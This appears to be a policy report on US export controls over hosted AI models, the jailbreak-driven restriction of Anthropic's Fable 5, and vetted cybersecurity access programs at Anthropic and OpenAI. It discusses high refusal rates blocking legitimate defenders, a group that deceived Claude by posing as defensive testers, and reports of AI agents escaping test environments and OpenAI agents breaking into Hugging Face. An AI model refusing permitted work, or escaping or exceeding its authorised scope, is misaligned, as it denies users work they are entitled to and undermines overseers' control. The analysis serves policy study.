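Another theory, which Just Security also proposed, is that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably applies to outputs that would help with cyberattacks, and the theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has yet requested amount at most to potential access.

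The outputs argument would also support a much narrower restriction. Most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with controlled technology, and License Exception ACE already lets Americans send many exploit techniques to private recipients in friendly countries. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access makes sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block dangerous answers. So the legal question depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

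The government's position also strengthens an argument for exempting Fable 5. Published software is outside the EAR, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption. The argument would ordinarily be weak because the public cannot download Fable 5. But if using the model is enough to receive it, Anthropic had arguably published it by offering it to hundreds of millions of people.

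### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items when their use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending at the end of June.

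The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Senate version may do little about hosted models, since its definition of cloud infrastructure services is too narrow even for renting chips, according to IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

Critics of the June letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on the Senate version, gives them some support by stating that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence than the bill.

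Legion sued the government in Washington on June 23, in a case that could have settled whether the letter was lawful. The company argued that the letter went beyond the authority granted by any statute that might support it. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

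Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate and was never a party to the suit. So no court ruled on whether hosted access is an export, and BIS can still send a similar letter to another company.

### What Anthropic changed

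To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The figure does not measure protection against other jailbreaks, including small variations on the technique that Amazon's researchers did not try.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many more. Even a small increase could affect many people. For example, if programmers sent Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking one more in every hundred would mean 100,000 more blocked requests daily. Security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards stopped routine defensive work.

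When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards also block it, the user may get much the same answer. This arrangement makes more sense for protecting abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed no such abilities.

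The company also promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also notify the agencies of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

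Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Such a scale would have given Lutnick and the company more definite criteria to argue about in June, though they could still have disagreed about the scores.

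HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also revised its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, a change that was not among the announced terms. With that data, Anthropic could apply a future order only to foreigners. American users would then be unaffected by the order itself, but Legion's Canadian developers would be in the same position as on June 12, and all users might have to provide identity documents to keep their access.

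### The executive order since June

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a different, voluntary process. Developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can assess the models' hacking abilities and other national security risks. Officials and developers can also choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

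Anthropic had done much of what the order calls for. It gave the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to test the safeguards, but still received the letter three days after release. In fairness to the administration, agencies had not yet written the procedures, which were due in August.

OpenAI voluntarily restricted its next model, GPT-5.6. It showed the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. The outcome resembled Anthropic's annex of the same day, in that a short list of approved recipients got access while everyone else waited, but OpenAI's customers had no license requirement to challenge in court.

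At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

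## Vetted access to AI models for cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting their models by use and by recipient when the Commerce Department intervened in June 2026. Both companies filter what the public can ask about hacking and relax the filter for customers whose identity and work they have checked. The companies set these rules themselves, although the US government helps apply the strictest of them.

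### Filtering requests by use

Anyone can open an account and use Anthropic's public models, so the company relies on misuse classifiers to limit what people do with them. In its account of the classifiers used with Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into three groups. The classifiers allow benign requests and block harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, which clearly concern cybersecurity but could come from a defender, such as a request to find a program's vulnerabilities.

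Anthropic has the classifier block some requests that are probably benign, in addition to dangerous ones, and calls this a "safety margin." Classifiers make mistakes, and without the margin, a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is could get through. The margin requires a request to look clearly safe before the classifier allows it. For example, a classifier with a wide margin might block a programmer's question about why a web server crashes when it receives a very long message. The question is probably ordinary debugging, but attackers are interested in crashes too.

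The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because one that gets a request only slightly past the classifier may produce an answer that was harmless anyway. Anthropic describes the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June this way. The company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

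According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the public models still have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work." The classifier acts on the text of a request, so a bank's security team gets the same refusal as a gang planning to rob the bank.

Anthropic does not say how often the filters block legitimate work, so the amount is hard to estimate. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and The Next Web called refusals the security sector's standing complaint.

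OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, completed 1.5 percent of the requests. OpenAI may be right to refuse nearly all of them when it does not know who is asking, because a hired tester and a criminal could both send the same requests. But this means that professionals can get almost no help with this kind of work from the public version.

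### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first chose which defenders would get access. In April 2026 it unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, and gave it to the participants in Project Glasswing. The project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new participants came from 15 countries and that Anthropic declined to name them.

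Glasswing was close to a pure end-user control. Participants got access because many people depended on their software or services, and the government chose approved recipients of Mythos 5 on a similar basis later that month. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would next give priority to more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. It also said it would not simply release the model with a filter because it knew of no developer whose safeguards were both strong and precise enough.

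OpenAI took applications instead. In April, it added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, giving more powerful tools to users who passed stricter identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Security teams that Anthropic had not picked for Glasswing could apply to a similar Anthropic program, the original Cyber Verification Program, but it only reduced the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

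### The Cyber Verification Program

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include its strongest Mythos models, but they differ in the work that the safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, describes the terms as of early December.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
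|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

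Every applicant has to prove their identity and describe their security work. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also has to attest that it protects its accounts, for example by replacing, at least every seven days, the keys its programs use to reach the model.

Applicants for the Red Team tier must also attest that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and limit outgoing network traffic. They need evidence that they do offensive work, preferably from a source Anthropic can check itself, such as a public registry. The company says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews each new organization with the US government. The applicant has to show that it has authority to test such systems and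 explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier.

Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, former Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, which has the loosest safeguards, without a new approval for current models. Companies that Anthropic chose in April therefore keep a level of access that newcomers doing the same work have to justify.

Some requests stay forbidden in every tier, including requests for help with mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference, and "any request with stated malicious intent." Malicious users can avoid the last prohibition by not stating their intent. Approval does not change the safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

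Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review what the automated systems flag. Some organizations are exempt from data retention. For customers like these, Anthropic is testing a system that flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November.

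Anthropic also tries to stop members from passing the access on. By default, they may use it only on their own systems or for independent bug bounty research. A security firm needs separate approval to use it for clients, and under the "managed service" option the clients receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet take applications for products that would let clients prompt the model themselves.

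The October page lists reasons for refusing an organization, including a main business outside defense or an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers the legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government will compel access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. License Exception ACE also treats government recipients as a special risk, but only in certain countries, while Anthropic's warning doesn't mention any country.

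### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI reorganized its own program in August under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for advanced research and authorized attacks, and includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for security.

The August test shows how far apart the tiers are. It covers only advanced requests, which are mainly Red's territory.

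| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the separate system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made little difference on these tasks because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different model for the testers. A separate classifier is much easier to adjust for one group of customers, since a provider can switch it off for an account without changing the model.

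OpenAI restricts approved users by model as well as by task. According to its help page of late November, the Blue tier alone reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier mainline models. A customer needs the Red tier for GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either tier. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although some may hold Red as an exception.

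OpenAI restricts access to the newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, further. It released the model on November 5, 2026, only to Red organizations that it had separately approved, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access. OpenAI first verifies each organization's security setup, and programs that call the model must connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

GPT-6 Cyber also differs in its training. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) connects this with a summer in which AI agents escaped from their test environments. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Export controls on hacking tools never had to deal with a tool that might attack the wrong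 network by itself, and checking the customer's identity does nothing to prevent such an attack.

Daybreak's rules forbid customers from compromising any system without authorization or exceeding the authorization they have. ACE uses much the same test of the owner's consent. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for others. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes logins hard to phish.

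### A bank, a researcher and a maintainer

A large bank might want its security staff to use the strongest models. Most of them need only Anthropic's Defense tier, which the bank could get within days. Its in-house red team, which tests the bank's own systems by attacking them, needs the Red Team tier. As evidence of a serious security program, the bank can send the cybersecurity section of its annual report. The bank also names the team's leader, gives the team's approximate size, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and includes a redacted test report or the testers' certifications. A large bank probably has all of this on file.

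If the review takes longer than two weeks, the bank can use the Defense tier in the meantime. The 75-user limit may be inconvenient because every administrator counts toward it. Operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify the bank for the Specialized tier, which is meant for teams that test systems such as those banks use to transfer money to each other. The bank can apply to OpenAI for Blue, then Red, then GPT-6 Cyber.

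If the bank hires an outside firm to do its testing, that firm has to apply instead. It needs both the Red Team tier and approval to work for clients.

An independent researcher in Nairobi who finds software flaws for bounties would have a shorter application but get less access. She can apply for the Defense tier with a paid Claude plan, a passport and a selfie, and may get an answer in two days. If Anthropic approves her, she can use Mythos to analyze malware and confirm that a flaw is real. But exploit development requires the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. Confirming a flaw and developing an exploit for it can be nearly the same work, as researchers pointed out when BIS tried to separate them in 2015. The safeguards may therefore block her when she tries to show a software company how serious a flaw is.

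A researcher who works alone could set up a company. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in its own name in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Without that or a similar credential, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work for a client. A researcher working alone cannot supply the second tester. She would also have to attest to background checks and the other security controls, some of which make little sense for a one-person company.

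Her location could also count against her. Anthropic wrote its warning about compelled access with organizations in mind, but the same concern applies to a person whose government can order her to hand over an account. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but new evidence would not change her country's laws.

At OpenAI she can apply for Blue, which would give her fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but only the standard version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The main practical difference between the two programs for individuals is that Anthropic offers them its strongest model for a limited range of tasks, while OpenAI offers them its strongest models only with the ordinary safeguards.

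A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program used in thousands of commercial products can do much of her work without special access, since Anthropic says its public models can review code and patch known issues. If the classifier interferes with her work, she can apply for the Defense tier on the same terms as the researcher. But the access program is not available on free accounts, and on the cheapest paid plan she would have to buy extra credits to use Mythos.

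Her project may also not be a legal entity. If ten volunteers run it without having registered an organization, they have no registration number to put on the form. Each of them would have to apply separately and show a government ID, including anyone who has contributed under a pseudonym for years.

An open-source maintainer can also get help from AI models without being vetted as a user. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. The maintainer receives the findings but no access to the model, which avoids most of the risk that she will misuse it. She still has to find time to check the reports and fix the code.

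### Whether the lists favor large firms

Andrew O'Shei, a developer who teaches in Paris, argued against these lists in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), the day after OpenAI released the model. He accepts that restricting such a model is practical, since it can write working exploits as well as patches. But he objects that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, although their products depend on open-source projects with no security budget. Their maintainers would be exposed when attackers get similar tools.

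The published rules partly support him. Only organizations can get GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Red Team tier, and established firms already have most of the required evidence. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which favors a company with millions of customers. But his description of verified corporate accounts leaves out the tiers for individuals, and Anthropic invites open-source maintainers to apply for one.

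Both companies have responded to this kind of criticism mostly by offering help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software or automate some of that work. OpenAI says that it wants to democratize access for defenders and that it is working with open-source developers to disclose and fix the flaws its models find.

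These offers help the maintainer more than the researcher in Nairobi. She wants the model itself to look for flaws in other people's software, so a free scan of her own code doesn't help her.

A reasonable argument for preferring organizations is that an employer can supervise its staff, while checking an individual's passport confirms who she is but does little to predict what she will do. But an organization with 75 approved users has 75 people who might misuse the access or lose control of an account, which makes it a much larger target than a lone researcher with a hardware key. Neither company has published figures on misuse by type of member, so it is hard to know whether the preference is justified.

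### What a head start is worth

Before these programs existed, researchers had argued for giving defenders better access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at IAPS, an AI policy institute, called this "differential access." It proposed that developers promote wide access to the less dangerous abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Some defenders would still get access to the riskiest abilities so that they could prepare for attackers having similar ones.

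Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. The figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

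Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody repairs it before an attacker finds it. A flaw that Glasswing's partners found in May could still be exploited in November if nobody had patched it. The survey figures count discoveries and do not measure how many systems became harder to break into. Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission two days after the new tiers and conceded then that the partners' work had not yet reduced the risk enough, even though vulnerabilities were easier to find than ever.

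OpenAI's test results are mixed on whether defenders need the most restricted models. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging how severe new flaws were. But Sol did better in a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short. Sol with Blue access also did better on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit. The less restricted tier may therefore be nearly as good or better for a defender who mainly wants to find and fix problems.

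The strongest testimony for Red comes from a customer, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had completed work in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement. Because Atkinson was comparing the model with older ones, it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer refusals and how much from a better model.

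All of this depends on how long the head start lasts. If an equally capable open model appears within months, as O'Shei expects in some form, defenders still waiting for approval will have gained nothing, and those who got access early will have benefited only from the vulnerabilities they fixed before then.

### False claims of defensive work

A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of how they will use an AI model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators got the campaign started by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

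Claude did not detect the deception in time. Anthropic detected the group because its activity went on long enough to look suspicious, but by then some of the break-ins had already happened. Over about the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts and notified the affected organizations. A licensing official who had approved a sale of spyware would have no such record of the buyer's activity to examine.

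Attackers should gain less today by lying about their purpose in a conversation, because the classifiers on the public models block ambiguous security requests whatever purpose the user gives. This also blocks honest defenders who explain why they are asking. Defenders, and attackers posing as them, have to go through the verification program to have their stated purpose accepted.

An identity check, a registration number and a client's test report are serious obstacles for a petty criminal. But a state intelligence service can register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, or it can take over the account of a firm that Anthropic has already approved. The rules on short-lived keys and stronger logins make the takeover harder, but they do little against a front company that does some genuine testing. The Defense tier requires less proof than such a company could provide.

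Monitoring after approval therefore matters at least as much as the application. It works best when the provider can connect many requests over time, since misuse may be visible only in the pattern. The exemptions from data retention weaken monitoring for this reason, and the system that Kovacs describes looks for misuse spread across many requests for the same reason. Even with complete records, reviewers have to tell an authorized attack from an unauthorized one. A red team and a spy may send the model the same commands for weeks. The red team has a letter of permission from the network's owner, but the model's provider may never have seen it.

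## Rules based on the ownership of the user

A company on the Entity List can order through an unlisted subsidiary, and a front company can pass an identity check because its registration papers are real. Governments and AI companies have tried to prevent both by restricting customers based on who owns them.

### The 50 percent rule

BIS long applied its Entity List restrictions only to the parties and addresses it had named. On September 30, 2025, it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule also covered companies owned by parties on BIS's military end-user list or by some people under Treasury sanctions.

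The holdings of several listed parties are added together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a drone maker and another owns 25 percent, the drone maker falls under the rule even if the two owners never cooperate. Indirect holdings count too. BIS borrowed the idea from the Treasury, which does not multiply shares down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a laboratory, the Treasury treats the laboratory as half owned by the listed company, although that company's economic stake is only a quarter.

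Under this rule, NSO Group could not buy American exploits through a new wholly owned subsidiary. But the rule covers only companies that a listed party owns, not its parent or sister companies. It also doesn't cover a new company that engineers start with their own money after leaving a listed one. And a listed owner that holds exactly half of a company can take it outside the rule by selling 1 percent to a friendly investor.

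The rule also makes checking customers much harder. An exporter can search a list of names in seconds, but has to piece together ownership from company registries, some of which publish very little. BIS told exporters that if they knew a customer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of that owner's stake, they had to resolve the question or get a license. An honest company could therefore lose a supplier because it could not prove that a listed shareholder's stake was small.

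The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, without considering the public comments on the rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry said it would keep its own controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

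Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January. The subsidiaries of listed companies have had more than a year to stock up on American products or change their shareholders.

Even with the rule in force, some front companies would be hard to spot. In July 2025, the American company Cadence Design Systems admitted selling chip design tools without a license. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence paid about $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. Because the center was the university under another name, the old rule already covered the sale, regardless of who owned the center. The difficulty was recognizing the buyer.

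### Renting chips instead of buying them

The United States already used an ownership test for advanced AI chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS confirmed that exporters needed a license to send the chips to a company headquartered in China or to its subsidiary in any other country. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center, because BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export.

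The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that gap with an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as authors.

The rule restricts the export of chips, not the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows the center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China and Iran. Officials review applications case by case, with no presumption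 of denial.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Thailand buys chips to serve German carmakers and two years later rents them to a company from Shanghai. The change of use counts as a new transfer, so the data center's owner or operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original sale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's older position on cloud computing without overturning it.

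Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Applying by then is not enough, and Miller & Chevalier had found that BIS was processing applications more slowly than in earlier years. A center that continues serving them without a license may "face future export restrictions." BIS also made assertions about the legality of past rentals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

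### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI developers. Running at 40 percent of full speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But a threshold of that size would still exempt a Chinese-owned hotel chain that rents a few dozen chips to run a booking assistant.

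A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its orders. BIS partly anticipated this by counting "linked" data centers together, which share resources and balance work as a single system. But a Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they would be adequate for running a finished model for its users.

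### Finding the ultimate parent

A company's place of registration is a poor guide to who runs it. The Alibaba group's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so a test based on headquarters covers it while one based on registration would not. The reference to the ultimate parent extends the rule to subsidiaries, however many holding companies lie in between.

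According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data centers and chip exporters must do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. This is more than BIS usually asks of a seller that has seen no red flags, and it is broader than the license requirement. For example, a Singaporean company with a 10 percent Chinese shareholder may not have a Chinese parent, but the data center has to look into the shareholder to be sure.

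Suppose a Singaporean firm wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Dubai. The registry shows that the firm belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the firm's director says that company's main investor is a fund in Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. The data center has to find out whether the fund controls the company or merely invests in it, and may have only the documents that the customer supplies. Even an accurate share register may not show who controls a business, because many Chinese internet groups control some of their businesses through contracts instead of shares.

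The customer may also be a reseller. The rule covers "direct or indirect access," so a Chinese company that rents through a middleman in Dubai still counts. The data center would have to identify the middleman's customers and then trace their owners. BIS had already imposed a related duty in January 2026, when it let some chips go to China. Recipients had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

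A Chinese AI company that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent in China may fall outside the rule, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing. Officials cannot easily tell whether such a company moved to escape Chinese control or American rules. The restricted group can also change when the list of arms-embargoed countries does. BIS removed Cambodia from that list in February 2026, so the rule does not cover Cambodian companies.

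### Harmless companies with the wrong parent

The Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars develops its vehicles mainly in Gothenburg, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of the company. If Volvo wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Finland to improve its collision warnings, the data center would need a license. The data center would not need one to rent the same chips to a Finnish company with no Chinese owner, whether for collision warnings or for writing malware.

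BIS's concern about parent companies has some basis, since a parent can order its subsidiary to hand over a trained model or lend its computing account. But that risk is a reason to examine particular subsidiaries, and the rule treats one with independent managers the same as one that exists only to sign rental contracts. A licensing officer can distinguish between them, but the customer has to wait for the review.

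The same rule also uses ownership to favor companies. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. The requirement does not apply to chips for American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An exporter that files them can therefore send chips to an American cloud company in Brazil without a license, but needs one to send chips to a Brazilian university.

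Diversion does happen. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) reports that a Chinese company bought smuggled chips, which reached it through a cloud partner. The company's founder is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. But one route through Singapore is not evidence about a university in Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice.

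BIS has also warned countries that they may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls if they tolerate evasion. That gives governments a reason to help with inspections, but much of the harm from such a penalty would fall on honest local companies.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption reduces over-capture considerably, since Chinese shopping and social media companies serve customers all over the world. But it also adds a test of use to a rule based on the recipient, so a data center that has identified a customer as Chinese must also establish what the customer is using the chips for.

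The answer may be fairly obvious for a company that only sells clothes, but it is harder to determine for ByteDance. The company recommends videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and develops the Doubao chatbots. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips, so ByteDance could truthfully say it was renting 5,000 of them for recommendations and later switch some to a language model.

The operator can see how many chips are busy, how much electricity they use and how much data passes between them. These signs help a little. A system that answers shoppers is likely to be busier in the evening than at four in the morning, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips working steadily for weeks. But companies also have to train their recommenders, and some newer ones use the same kind of neural network as chatbots, so the patterns can look alike. A customer that knew what the operator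 was watching for could also train language models only at night, or on only a fraction of the chips.

To be more certain, the operator would have to inspect the customer's programs and data. Cloud customers usually encrypt both and would object to revealing trade secrets to the operator. A workable compromise might be to keep the exempt chips in a separate cluster, have an independent auditor inspect the software unannounced, and require the customer to keep records of every large job. These measures would catch careless violations but would be less effective against a customer willing to falsify the records, and they might cost more than a small data center earns from the contract.

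Most operators will probably start by asking the customer for a signed statement that the chips are for recommendations. This has the same weakness as a police force's promise about spyware, although a data center operator can more easily tell than a spyware seller when the promise is broken. The operator is liable if it has "knowledge" of another use, and refusing to look at its power and traffic records may not protect it, because of BIS's stance on self-blinding.

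### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic adopted an ownership test more than a year before BIS's rule on rented chips. It had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organizations, wherever they operate, if their ownership subjects them to control from a region where it does not sell Claude. This includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

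| Rule | Whose ownership matters | Test | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Parties on certain US lists | 50 percent or more, added together | American goods, software and technology |
| Remote access rule | Companies headquartered in China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Location of the ultimate parent | Chips for data centers that serve them above the threshold |
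| Anthropic's terms | Companies headquartered where Anthropic does not sell | More than 50 percent, or other control | Use of Claude |

The difference between "50 percent or more" and "more than 50 percent" matters for joint ventures. If a Chinese company and a French company each own half of a laboratory, it meets only the first test. Anthropic could still exclude the laboratory on the ground that the Chinese partner controls it.

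Anthropic's ban has no threshold for computing power and no exemption for harmless uses. On a literal reading, Volvo could not use Claude even to translate an owner's manual. The ban is also wider than BIS's rule because Anthropic has no licensing office that can approve customers case by case. But Volvo can switch to another company's model, whereas a government rule on chips affects every supplier at once.

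### Customers that hide their owners

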